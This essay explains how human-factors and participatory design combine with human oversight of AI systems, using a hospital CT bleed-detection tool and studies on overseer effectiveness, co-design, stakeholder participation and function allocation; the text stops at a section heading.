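# Combining human-factors design with human-in-the-loop oversight in AI development

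## What human-factors design and human-in-the-loop oversight each do

Human-factors design and human-in-the-loop oversight are two ways of fitting AI systems to the people who work with them and are affected by the results. In human-factors design, designers study people and their work, and often involve them in the project early enough to change the system. In human-in-the-loop oversight, an organisation has people help train or run the system by labelling the examples it learns from, approving its decisions, or watching it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The two practices developed in different professions, and a project can easily have one without the other.

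### Terms from the design side

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the discipline that fits tasks, tools and organisations to what people can perceive, decide and do. In *What is ergonomics?*, FEES, the federation of European ergonomics societies, reprints the definition that the International Ergonomics Association adopted in August 2000. It describes ergonomics as both the science of how people interact with the other parts of a system and the profession that applies this science to design, to improve human well-being and overall system performance. A tool that speeds up a department but wears out its staff serves only the second aim. Some ergonomists work on posture and lifting, but AI oversight draws more on cognitive ergonomics, which deals with perception, memory and decision-making, and on organisational ergonomics, under which FEES lists teamwork, working hours and participatory design.

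The sociotechnical approach means designing the technology, the people's work and the organisation together, because the result depends on all three. Enid Mumford, a British social scientist who applied the approach to computer systems, described its objective in *Socio-Technical Design* (2000) as "the joint optimization of the social and technical systems". In her account, the social system includes how people form teams and coordinate, and how much responsibility managers delegate to them. In a hospital, the staff rota and the rule about who telephones whom are as much a part of the design as the software.

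The approach began in British coal mines, where researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations published their first study in 1951. Mechanised "longwall" mining had broken up the small, self-organising groups in which miners used to work. According to Psych Safety's summary, this also broke up the social basis of both safety and productivity. In *Socio technical approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues carried the idea into later research in the Durham pits, where they treated each production unit as one system with a technical and a social side. Scandinavian researchers, unions and governments then made it a question of democracy at work. Norway began its Industrial Democracy Programme in 1962, and a group under Kristen Nygaard at the Norwegian Computing Centre later taught trade unions about technology so that they could bargain over it. Mumford counts between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement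 projects in Swedish industry by 1973. She also reports that few of the companies that tried to restructure themselves in the 1970s had any long-term success.

Most software teams today meet these ideas as human-centred design. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets it out in ISO 9241-210, part of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which it reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprints the text unchanged in *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023). The standard has six principles: designers should understand the users, their tasks and their surroundings; involve users throughout; let evaluation by users drive the design; repeat the cycle; consider the whole experience of use; and assemble a multidisciplinary team.

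In participatory design, future users or affected people help make the decisions. The ISO text requires only that user involvement be "active", which can mean taking part in design, supplying data or evaluating a proposed solution. A company that interviews twenty doctors and tests a prototype on ten of them has therefore involved its users in ISO's sense, even if none of the doctors could have changed anything the company wanted to keep.

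### What "in the loop" can mean

Suppose a hospital has bought an AI tool that examines CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) and flags any that appear to show bleeding. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, checks the flagged scans. Most people would say this hospital has a human in the loop, but they would probably say the same of several quite different arrangements.

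*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a systematic review with a core of 134 studies, notes that the field has no standard terminology. It uses "human-in-the-loop" as an umbrella term for any design in which human input has a practical effect on how developers build a system or how an organisation deploys, supervises or governs it. That definition covers at least three jobs.

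One human role is to supply labels and feedback for training. Before the hospital bought its tool, radiologists marked the bleeding on many old scans, and the developers trained the model on those marks. To save the experts' time, developers can use active learning, in which the model selects the examples for people to label, such as those it is least confident about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use for language models, people compare two outputs and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those choices and use it to train the language model. The people who do this work influence how a system behaves, but they take no part in the individual decisions it later makes.

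The second job is accepting or rejecting individual decisions that the system proposes. Lazaros and colleagues give the example of an emergency department physician who does this with a model's suggested level of urgency for a patient. The third job is supervising a running system, which acts without prior approval while a person watches for problems.

Human oversight is a narrower term than human-in-the-loop. It means the work of an overseer, a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. This includes approval and supervision but usually not labelling, because an annotator who marks old scans is in the training loop but does not monitor the system or intervene in what it does.

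Writers also distinguish people in, on and over the loop. With a person in the loop, the system cannot proceed without her approval, so the tool's alert waits until the radiologist confirms it. With a person on the loop, the system proceeds by itself but she can intervene. The alert goes straight to the emergency team, and the radiologist can withdraw it. A person over the loop sets the goals and limits within which the system works. For example, a hospital committee might restrict the tool to adult patients, though its members may never see a scan. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, describe a similar position as "human-in-command", which includes deciding when to use a system at all.

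Papers define the labels differently, though. Kowald and colleagues count a person as in the loop if she *can* intervene in a decision, while Lazaros and colleagues require that the system need her. Asking what happens if the person does nothing is more informative. If the radiologist is called away for an hour, the alerts either stop or go out unchecked, and each poses a different risk to a patient with a bleeding brain.

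### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person's position relative to the loop does not determine whether her oversight is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), be able to carry it out (self-control), know that the risk exists and that the action would help (epistemic access), and want to help (fitting intentions).

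**Causal power** is the ability to change the system or at least its effects. The radiologist has it if she can cancel a false alarm or report a bleed that the tool missed, and if the doctors who treat the patient get her correction before they act. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces that disregard the person's actions by default. In the hospital, a "reject" button would be a pseudo-option if it greyed out an entry on the radiologist's screen while the alert stayed on the emergency team's phones. An option still counts as real if using it has drawbacks.

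**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision. The radiologist needs to see the whole scan, not only the slice the tool has marked. She also needs to know roughly what the tool can and cannot detect, what state it is in, and what will follow if she overrules it. Sterz and colleagues stress that her knowledge has to be sufficient for the purpose, not perfect. They also point out that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its outputs. For example, if the patient moved during the scan, the radiologist should know that the tool was working from blurred images.

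**Self-control** here means the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. The paper's example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep can also cause a loss of self-control. A radiologist near the end of a night shift, after a long run of normal scans, may have a working button and all the knowledge she needs and still miss a bleed.

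**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer intends to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Overseers can fail to do this out of ill will, but conflicts between their roles are probably a more common cause. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates from an AI ranking and also correct the ranking for unfairness, two duties that can conflict. A radiologist whose department judges her by the number of scans she reads per hour has a similar problem with a doubtful flag that would take ten minutes to resolve. Having to explain her decisions could keep her attentive, but if the hospital requires a written report only when she overrules the tool, agreeing with it becomes easier.

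On this account the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A radiologist who had no time to open a scan is not morally responsible for the bleed that nobody saw, even though her signature is on the report. (Sterz and colleagues caution that the law may well see it differently.)

A weakness of the definition is that any failure can be explained after the fact as a lack of one of the four conditions. The conditions come in degrees, and words such as "sufficient" are deliberately vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. If a rested, well-informed and well-meaning radiologist misses a small bleed, one can always conclude that her epistemic access was insufficient. The conditions work well as a checklist for finding out what is wrong with an arrangement, but only measurement can show whether overseers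 actually catch errors, and the paper, which is conceptual, contains no measurements of its own.

### How design and oversight depend on each other

The overseer controls rather little of this herself. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that typically help or hinder her. Five are features of the technology, such as the means of intervention or the explanations that accompany an output. Six concern the overseer as an individual, including her training, expertise and exhaustion. The other five concern her working environment, where time pressure, for example, can damage both epistemic access and causal power. They offer the list as examples, so the exact count means little, but eleven of the sixteen factors lie outside the software, as a sociotechnical designer would expect.

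Design in this wide sense creates or removes the four conditions. Software engineers determine whether the radiologist's correction reaches the ward. Whoever draws up the rota determines how tired she is, and whoever negotiated the purchase determined whether the hospital would learn which patients the vendor had tested the tool on. Kowald and colleagues accordingly begin their discussion of how to establish oversight with sociotechnical and human-centred design methods. The ISO text, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, also warns that in practice, projects that plan human-centred design badly tend to underestimate how much people will have to do. For example, a system meant to be fully automatic may end up needing a good deal of human work. If the need for a checker emerges only after the vendor has finished the hospital's tool, the checker has to work with whatever screen and time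 are available.

Design also depends on oversight, because oversight produces evidence that designers could not have had at the start. ISO expects user feedback during operation to reveal long-term problems and inform future designs. Albert Cherns's 1976 principles of sociotechnical design include one he called incompletion, which Mumford sums up as "Design never stops." Suppose the radiologist keeps rejecting flags on harmless calcium deposits, which look bright on a CT scan much as fresh blood does. A record of her rejections shows the developers what to fix. However, the record contains only the cases in which she and the tool disagreed, so it omits any bleed that both of them missed.

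A hospital needs both human-factors design and human oversight. Suppose a vendor interviews radiologists at length and builds a tool they like, but the hospital connects it directly to the emergency team's phones. The radiologists have influenced the design, but they have no causal power to stop a false alarm. If a radiologist must instead approve every alert, but has fifteen seconds for each and sees only one marked slice, she has authority without the time and knowledge to use it. Mumford describes a similar problem in factories, where "semi-autonomous" groups had the authority to make decisions but could lack the means, such as a good information system, while "self-managing" groups had both. The approval button may even do harm, because it makes the tool look supervised. Sterz and colleagues cite critics who fear that human oversight can merely legitimise imperfect systems.

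### Designers, users, overseers and affected people

So far the radiologist has stood for everyone on the human side, but designers, users and overseers can be different people. The designers decide what the tool does and how it fits into the work. Here they are the vendor's staff and, to some extent, the hospital's managers. ISO's broad definition of a user includes people who operate a system, use its output or maintain it, so the emergency doctor who acts on an alert is a user even if she never opens the software. The overseer may be one of these users, as the radiologist is when she relies on the flags to prioritize her work and is also responsible for catching the tool's mistakes. The overseer may also be someone else, such as a senior colleague who reviews the tool's record every month.

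Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a system's decisions, whether or not they use the system. They include the patient whose scan is flagged and the patient whose scan waits longer because a false alarm moved someone else ahead of him, though he will probably never find out. Kowald and colleagues distinguish oversight from human agency, the broader idea that people should control the important parts of their own lives, and hold that users should be able to question an AI system's decisions. Patients have a strong claim to agency in this sense but take no part in oversight.

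These people want different things. The vendor may prefer a tool that flags even doubtful cases, since a missed bleed would hurt its reputation more than a false alarm would, while each false alarm takes up the radiologist's time and can delay another patient. Participation does not remove these differences. In the 1970s, Mumford reports, Danish companies that let employees help design their own work found that different groups of employees had different interests and wanted different solutions. In West Germany, reformers worked through works councils and trade unions, and sociotechnical consultants from other countries criticised them for leaving shop-floor workers out of the discussions. A radiologist on the vendor's design team is in a similar position to those union representatives. She can speak with some authority for radiologists, but with less for those who work nights in a small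 hospital, and she can hardly speak for waiting patients at all.

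## Involving people at every design step

A project should involve different people depending on what it is deciding. A radiologist can tell the vendor of the CT tool how she reads a scan, but patients should also have a say in whether an algorithm influences who waits. The table lists the steps for the hospital's tool, from choosing a problem to maintenance, and links each one to a decision about oversight. Real projects move back and forth between the steps.

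| Step | Who takes part | Main method | Oversight decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Patients, emergency staff, radiologists, managers | Interviews and open meetings | Whether to use AI at all, and which errors would be worst |
| Study of the work | Senior and junior radiologists, emergency doctors | Observation, cognitive task analysis | What an overseer must know to recognise a wrong flag |
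| Requirements | The same staff with the vendor's engineers | Workshop on a written list of needs | What information, powers and time the overseer gets |
| Prototype | Future overseers and designers | Co-design workshop with mock-ups | Which controls the screen offers |
| Trial use | Radiologists under normal working conditions | Simulation, then a pilot in one department | Whether one person can keep up with the alerts |
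| Deployment | Staff, managers, patient representatives | Acceptance tests, a written charter | Who may stop the tool, and how a patient can contest a result |
| Maintenance | Overseers, patient representatives, auditors | Review of corrections and complaints, audits | When to retrain, restrict or withdraw the tool |

Early design steps limit what later ones can achieve. *Participatory AI* (2025), a collection of case studies in the Scandinavian tradition, describes Wikinsert, a project in which the community chose a tool that would assist its members over one that would do the work for them. If the developers had brought people in only to test a finished automatic tool, they could have commented on its interface but would have had little say in whether to automate the work.

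Trial use can begin with a simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. Radiologists review old scans whose correct readings are already known, with the phone calls and other interruptions of a normal shift, while the designers watch what happens when three alerts arrive at once.

### Finding out what experts know

Experts are poor at describing their own work. When they explain a task aloud, they may leave out up to 70% of its components and decision steps, according to *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022). The paper cites this figure from a study on the teaching of one emergency airway procedure, so it may be different for reading scans. A designer who only asks a radiologist what she needs on the screen will therefore get an incomplete list.

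Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and weigh when they make decisions. Swaby and colleagues found 80 studies that applied it to qualified clinicians' decisions, and seven of those used it to learn whether a support tool was warranted. The most common technique was the critical decision method, in which an interviewer asks an expert to retell a difficult case she handled and looks for the cues and patterns that a less experienced colleague might have missed.

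Assadi, Laussen and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management*, used this method to design a tool for emergency doctors who treat children born with heart defects. They analysed two-hour interviews with six heart specialists and seven emergency doctors. One emergency doctor recalled a child whose lungs were receiving too little blood because blood flow out of the heart was obstructed. Treatment had focused on a lung problem because the obstruction was not clearly understood. The heart specialists, by contrast, began with a child's anatomy and used it to work out how the blood must be flowing.

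The researchers turned this difference into a "decision requirement", a statement of what the doctor must be able to work out. Here, the doctor had to understand how the individual child's circulation works, given the anatomy of the heart. The requirement led to items for the screen such as a picture of the child's heart in its current state and the child's usual vital signs, since an oxygen level that is normal for one child may be an emergency for another. Five heart specialists and two emergency doctors then spent half a day sketching the information they would need for an invented case, and the team built a prototype from the results.

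An analysis like this shows what epistemic access (the overseer's knowledge of the situation) would involve in a particular job. A doctor checking an AI warning about one of these children would need to know the child's normal values. The design also includes contact details for heart specialists, so a doctor who doubts her own judgment can consult them.

However, Assadi and colleagues recruited participants from one large academic children's hospital, although heart expertise is scarcest in community emergency departments. Their paper also does not cover the prototype's evaluation. Interviews about difficult cases can also miss the routine work that takes up most of an overseer's time. *Designing for implementation*, a study of screening for partner violence in Canadian trauma care, therefore combined such interviews with others that break ordinary tasks into steps.

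### Twelve people check an AI's grading

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had people oversee AI before any design work began. They held four co-design workshops, in which future users work out a design together. Each workshop had three participants and two two-hour sessions. Six participants were computer science students and six were psychologists, mostly doctoral students. All had graded students' work before, but not with AI.

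In the first session, participants received 82 answers, 41 for each of two exercises, along with a sample solution and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Each group then sorted its experiences and needs into a shared diagram. In the second session, the groups drew paper mock-ups of the screen they would have liked.

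Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the model's. They soon found that they could not finish this way and that it saved no work. One participant blamed the formatting of the answers for bringing back old grading habits. Others felt bored, frustrated or useless. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full points, unusual answers, or students the model had given a failing grade.

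Faas and colleagues derived four user requirements from the discussions. Overseers want to know their role and responsibilities. They want to know what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions. They want their contribution to matter, for example by saving a student from failing because of a machine's error. They also want contact with other people and with the AI. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share the oddest answers.

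The researchers then compared these wishes with the SMART model of work design, an existing psychological model of what makes work satisfying in the long run. According to this model, good work is stimulating and allows mastery, which means that people understand their task and can tell how well they are doing it. It also gives them autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. Checking a machine's output can easily fail on all five counts, and an overseer who is bored or unsure what her job is will probably find it harder to stay attentive.

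The comparison produced twelve considerations for designers. Some are very general, such as encouraging variety in the skills that overseers use, but the examples from the workshops are more concrete:

- Leave out the "accept" button for individual answers, because it invites the overseer to regrade every one.
- Let the overseer ask the AI to re-evaluate an answer, so that she does not slip back into grading it herself.
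- Show the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which may reveal its strengths and weaknesses better than a figure for each answer.
- Put borderline cases in an area of their own, where the overseer can prevent an unjust fail.
- Show the effect of her work, such as the number of students who passed because she intervened.

The design features participants want do not always make oversight effective. An overseer who can only request a re-evaluation has less causal power, because the model may repeat its mistake. Checking only the students who failed leaves overly generous grades uncorrected. One participant argued that too many points do not hurt a student, but an examinations office might disagree. Some groups also wanted the AI to appear as a colleague, in one case as a dancing penguin. Faas et al. warn that this could make overseers more biased.

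Twelve people are enough to show that a problem exists. If all four groups slip back into grading, designers of similar systems should expect it too. Workshops can also produce ideas the designers would not have had, but they cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere. The study did not measure how many of the model's errors anyone caught, so it provides no evidence that overseers would catch more without an accept button. Faas and colleagues point out that their considerations fit the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, but this is weak confirmation because Markus Langer is an author of both papers.

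### Giving affected people a share in decisions

The graders could redesign the screen, but the researchers had already decided that an AI would do the grading. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) want affected people to share in that kind of decision too. In *Co-Producing AI*, they propose a five-phase lifecycle in which citizens, domain specialists and technologists decide together.

In co-framing, people whom the system is likely to affect help to define the problem, draft an initial list of risks and plan the participation. In co-design, participants choose data sources, model types and ideas for the interface. In co-implementation, citizen partners review data summaries and error reports while engineers prepare the data and train the model. In co-deployment, citizen representatives test the system alongside domain experts, a charter assigns responsibility for harms that emerge later,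 and affected people get a way to contest results. In co-maintenance, regular audits compare the system with its original aims, and a citizens' assembly or standing committee may recommend that the operator update, suspend or retire it.

The hospital would involve patient representatives before there was a tool to test. For example, when the hospital decided how long an unflagged scan may wait, a representative could speak for patients who would wait longer because the tool wrongly flagged someone else's scan.

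The lifecycle shifts decision rights through shared checkpoints and a community veto. It is less clear how the veto would work. A committee that can only recommend suspension has less power than one that can order it. If a community vetoes a tool that the hospital's doctors consider necessary for safety, the hospital is still responsible for its patients. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine such conflicts in practice.

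The lifecycle is based on a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal with nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, even though the proposal is meant to give them more power. The lifecycle has not been tested, so its costs and its effect on harm are unknown.

### What companies do instead

Companies already consult stakeholders, but they mostly choose people who matter to the business. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares this practice with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including intergovernmental bodies and civil-society groups. Together, the documents describe five hoped-for benefits of participation: giving affected people more power over decisions, understanding the social setting better, recognising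 risks earlier, building public understanding and trust, and enabling public scrutiny. Twenty-six of the 29 organisations encouraged giving affected people more power.

The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one specific system each, and interviewed ten of them. In the survey, 58% had involved typical end users. 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. The survey found no statistically significant relationship between whether practitioners expected their system to affect a group and whether they involved that group.

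Their reasons and methods were similarly commercial. The most common motives included understanding stakeholders' needs (58%), improving usability (48%) and meeting customers' expectations (41%), while 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected. Outsiders mostly took part through prototype tests (42%) or usability tests (41%), which usually come after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with its users or other affected people.

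This practice misses most of the aims of the guidance because a company has little commercial reason to pursue them. The vendor of the CT tool profits from learning what radiologists want, since an unpopular tool will not sell. Patients do not buy the tool, and consulting them may produce unwelcome answers. Eight of the ten interviewees described potential conflicts between commercial interests and what stakeholders might say, and seven described conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about bad publicity. Kallina and colleagues say current practice helps somewhat with understanding the setting and anticipating risks, but only for groups that matter to the company's revenue.

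The sample was mostly male and UK-based. The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, so they probably attracted people who favour it, and practice elsewhere may well be worse. Academic projects don't offer a clear model either. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles in which most projects gave stakeholders no influence over the core objectives.

They see law as the most promising way to change the incentives. An impact assessment at the start of a project could require a company to report how it had agreed on the system's objective with affected communities. Their survey gives this idea some support. Only 28% of respondents named legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked this reason second in importance.

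### Objections to participation

*RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises the criticism that some projects are "participation washing", in which designers benefit at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. *ONION* (2025) recounts a related distinction between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label scans contribute work, and a patient panel that meets once, after the hospital has signed the contract, is at best consultation.

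*Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study of students' recommendations for AI rules in a design course, argues that projects can avoid tokenism by involving people earlier, sharing authority with them and making dissent safe. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", which records what a community contributed and how it changed the system. A ledger would make it much easier to prove that a hospital had ignored its patient panel, though it would not by itself prevent this.

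Participation also has drawbacks. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* notes that involving patients in research takes extra time, and that earlier reviews of user involvement found misunderstandings, conflicts with developers and raised expectations. *Participatory AI* argues that early participation reduces later costs, citing the Wikinsert community, whose refusal of automation kept the developers from building features that nobody wanted. This is plausible, but one project cannot show how often the savings outweigh the drawbacks.

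The people who come to workshops may not be typical. In one case in *Participatory AI*, participation was uneven across freelancers, studios and marginalised groups. Participants in the Montréal workshops suggested recruiting through community organisations and trade unions, and one said that monthly meetings would be sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Such measures bring in people who would otherwise stay away, but five patients still cannot represent a city. It seems safer to treat what they report as possible problems that the hospital can look for in its records or ask about in a larger survey.

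Even a representative group will disagree. *Which Humans?* (2025) points out that the values behind a design can conflict with each other, and that building one system for many places can conflict with a particular community's needs. Its example is child welfare, where algorithms help to decide where a child will live, and caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves all have a stake. Projects that ask outsiders to help write a language model's principles face the same difficulty. Mushkani and colleagues recommend neutral facilitators, enough time for everyone to speak, and perhaps a vote. A vote would settle the matter, but it may go against the foster children, who have the most to lose. None of these recommendations removes that objection, though a ledger would at least show whose wishes prevailed.

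### Does participation produce better systems?

The best test would compare two versions of the same system, one built with its users and one without them. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021) came fairly close in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, although the alert they studied followed fixed rules rather than using a trained model. It reminded clinicians to prescribe beta-blockers to certain patients with heart failure. The researchers randomly assigned 28 clinics to either the software vendor's standard alert or one they had developed with repeated input from clinicians and patients.

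Clinicians adopted 62% of the alerts developed with users and 29% of the standard ones. An alert counted as adopted if the clinician did anything other than dismiss it outright. The alerts developed with users led to a prescription in 14% of cases, and the standard alerts never did.

However, the two alerts differed in several ways. Only the standard alert had a dismiss button. The easiest way to close the alert developed with users was to press "accept", which prepared an order for the drug, and two clinicians ordered the drug by accident. (The researchers excluded these orders from the prescribing results.) This alert also displayed recent blood pressure and heart rate, and let clinicians prepare the order without opening another screen. User input may well have led to some of these features, but the trial cannot separate the effect of participation from that of the missing button. A higher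 acceptance rate is not necessarily better oversight, because an overseer must also reject bad advice.

*The Right to AI* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It describes a participatory project whose algorithm, when tested on historical data, produced more equitable outcomes than human-led methods. This comparison does not show what an algorithm built without participation would have achieved.

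Research on health programmes outside AI does not establish whether co-design improves outcomes either. *The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults* pooled two studies with 433 participants and found no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that a worthwhile benefit remains possible. In digital health, *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* covered 21 earlier reviews and rated them all as critically low in quality. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* found no study that tested the effect of participation itself, and calls for controlled trials that vary how much people take part, including not at all. An equivalent trial for AI oversight could give two teams the same model and budget, let only one work with overseers and affected people, and count how many of the model's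 errors overseers catch with each design.

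## Dividing tasks and authority between people and AI

Once a hospital knows what its staff and patients want from a CT tool, someone has to decide which parts of the work the tool will do and which people will do. Human-factors researchers call this function allocation. It covers authority as well as tasks, since a radiologist who checks alerts also needs the authority to stop one.

### From a list of strengths to stages of automation

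The oldest method is to compare people with machines and give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each did better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

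Parts of the list are out of date. Recognising patterns in images was a human strength in 1951, but the hospital now wants a machine to do it. The method also assumes that tasks can be separated cleanly. A radiologist who must confirm the tool's finding of bleeding has to look at the scan too, so giving the tool the task of finding it does not relieve her of that work.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. Their ten-point scale for choosing an action runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the person. The differences between the middle levels matter most for oversight. At level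 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

The CT tool could be highly automated in its analysis, where it calculates the probability of bleeding, and much less automated in the steps that follow. The tool works at level 5 when the radiologist is in the loop, and at level 7 when she is on the loop and can withdraw an alert after it has gone out. At level 6, it would hold each alert for, say, two minutes so that she could cancel it. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to judge a proposed level first by its effect on the person, including her workload, her situation awareness (her grasp of what is happening and what comes next) and her skills. They advised designers to consider next how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of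 a wrong action would be.

The level can also vary from case to case. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts prostate MRI scans. When the model is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. The paper cites an estimate that such sorting reduces radiologists' workload by 12.5%. However, a cancer that the model confidently misses never reaches a radiologist, so only a later check of the cleared scans could find it.

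Interdependence analysis, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out in *Coactive Design* (2014), helps a designer work out what the person and the AI need from each other, which neither the list nor the four stages covers. The designer breaks the work into small steps and asks, for each one, who could do it, how reliably, and whether the other side could help. The answers show what each must be able to see, predict and direct. For the step "tell fresh blood from a calcium deposit", the tool can measure brightness but may not have the patient's history. The radiologist knows the history but may miss a faint spot without help. The screen should therefore show her the spot on the full scan beside any earlier scans, and she needs a way to mark the tool's result as wrong.

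*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that air traffic controllers coordinate through shared objects such as flight strips, which record each aircraft's details. If a designer overlooks such links, automating one controller's task can disrupt that coordination. An automatic conflict alert reduces the need for scanning, but someone then has to work out why it went off and whether it is false.

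### The job that is left over

Many projects skip this analysis. They automate whatever the technology can do and leave the rest to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the result in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often the hardest, and nobody planned them as a job. Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, although they now have little practice at the work.

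If the CT tool clears the obviously normal scans, the radiologist is left with doubtful cases, blurred images and technical faults. She may read fewer scans a day and still finish more tired, and a trainee beside her will see few of the normal scans that teach radiologists what normal looks like. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They also note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

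Another difficulty is that people may be asked to check a machine that was bought because it does the task better than they do. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that some researchers, citing Bainbridge, consider this impossible. That seems too strong for the radiologist. A tool can be better on average and still fail on cases that she finds easy, such as a scan taken after surgery, and she may have information about the patient that the tool lacks. The difficulty still means that the designer can't simply ask her to check the tool, but has to specify which errors she can realistically catch and what she will use to catch them.

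### Two layers and three kinds of oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for recording how tasks and authority are divided. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and separates the work from its oversight. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the task of reducing risk, the people assigned to it, any technology that helps them, and the organisation they work in.

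In the head-CT example, the task is to read scans accurately and quickly enough to guide treatment. The main risks are missed bleeds and false alarms. The tool's known sources of error include movement during the scan, calcium deposits and changes from earlier surgery. Organisational factors include the rota, the rules for reporting critical findings and the outside companies that may read scans at night, possibly with a different AI tool.

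They then divide oversight into three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In all three, overseers repeat the same cycle: they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and each intervention changes what they see next. The table condenses the template that Gaube and colleagues completed for the tool.

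| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety team, system designers | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies |
| Monitor | Flags and confidence scores, compared with the scan and the patient's history, continuously | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT faults and reporting times, weekly or monthly and after incidents | Audit findings and reports of harm, periodically and after serious incidents |
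| Assess risk | Could following or ignoring this flag harm the patient? | Is the error recurring, how widely, and why? | Does the use breach the tool's approval or exceed the permitted risk? |
| Decide | Own judgement, with fixed rules for critical findings | Safety board, under a set procedure | Formal legal procedure |
| Intervene | Override the tool, reread the scan, ask a colleague, alert the surgeons | Retrain the model, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend use | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |
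| What can go wrong | Too many alerts, time pressure, doubt about when to step in | Late detection, averages that hide serious errors | Rules that lag behind practice or lack clinical detail |

The columns describe roles, so one person can appear in several of them, and the radiologist can pass on a problem that she cannot solve herself. If the tool keeps flagging calcium deposits, she can protect each patient by rejecting the flag, but only the systemic overseers can have the model retrained. The prostate system finalises its confident negatives before any radiologist sees the scans, so oversight of those results is almost entirely systemic.

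Gaube and colleagues also applied the template to hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician monitors the system's accuracy and fairness across groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

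Writing down these roles and their decision thresholds revealed a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each of the two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other. In the completed template, the manager can ignore a score but cannot stop the system, while the technician can stop it but sees benchmarks instead of interviews. A manager who notices a garbled transcript may assume that the technician's dashboard has flagged the fault. The technician, seeing no warning, may assume that the managers are correcting individual cases. Everyone is told to intervene at their own discretion, so nobody has clearly failed if nobody acts. A written rule could close this gap, for example by requiring the technician to investigate after three unusable transcripts in a week.

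This is useful evidence that the template can expose a flaw on paper, but weaker evidence that it improves oversight, because teams of the paper's co-authors filled it in and did not measure whether any organisation caught more errors afterwards.

### What authority requires in practice

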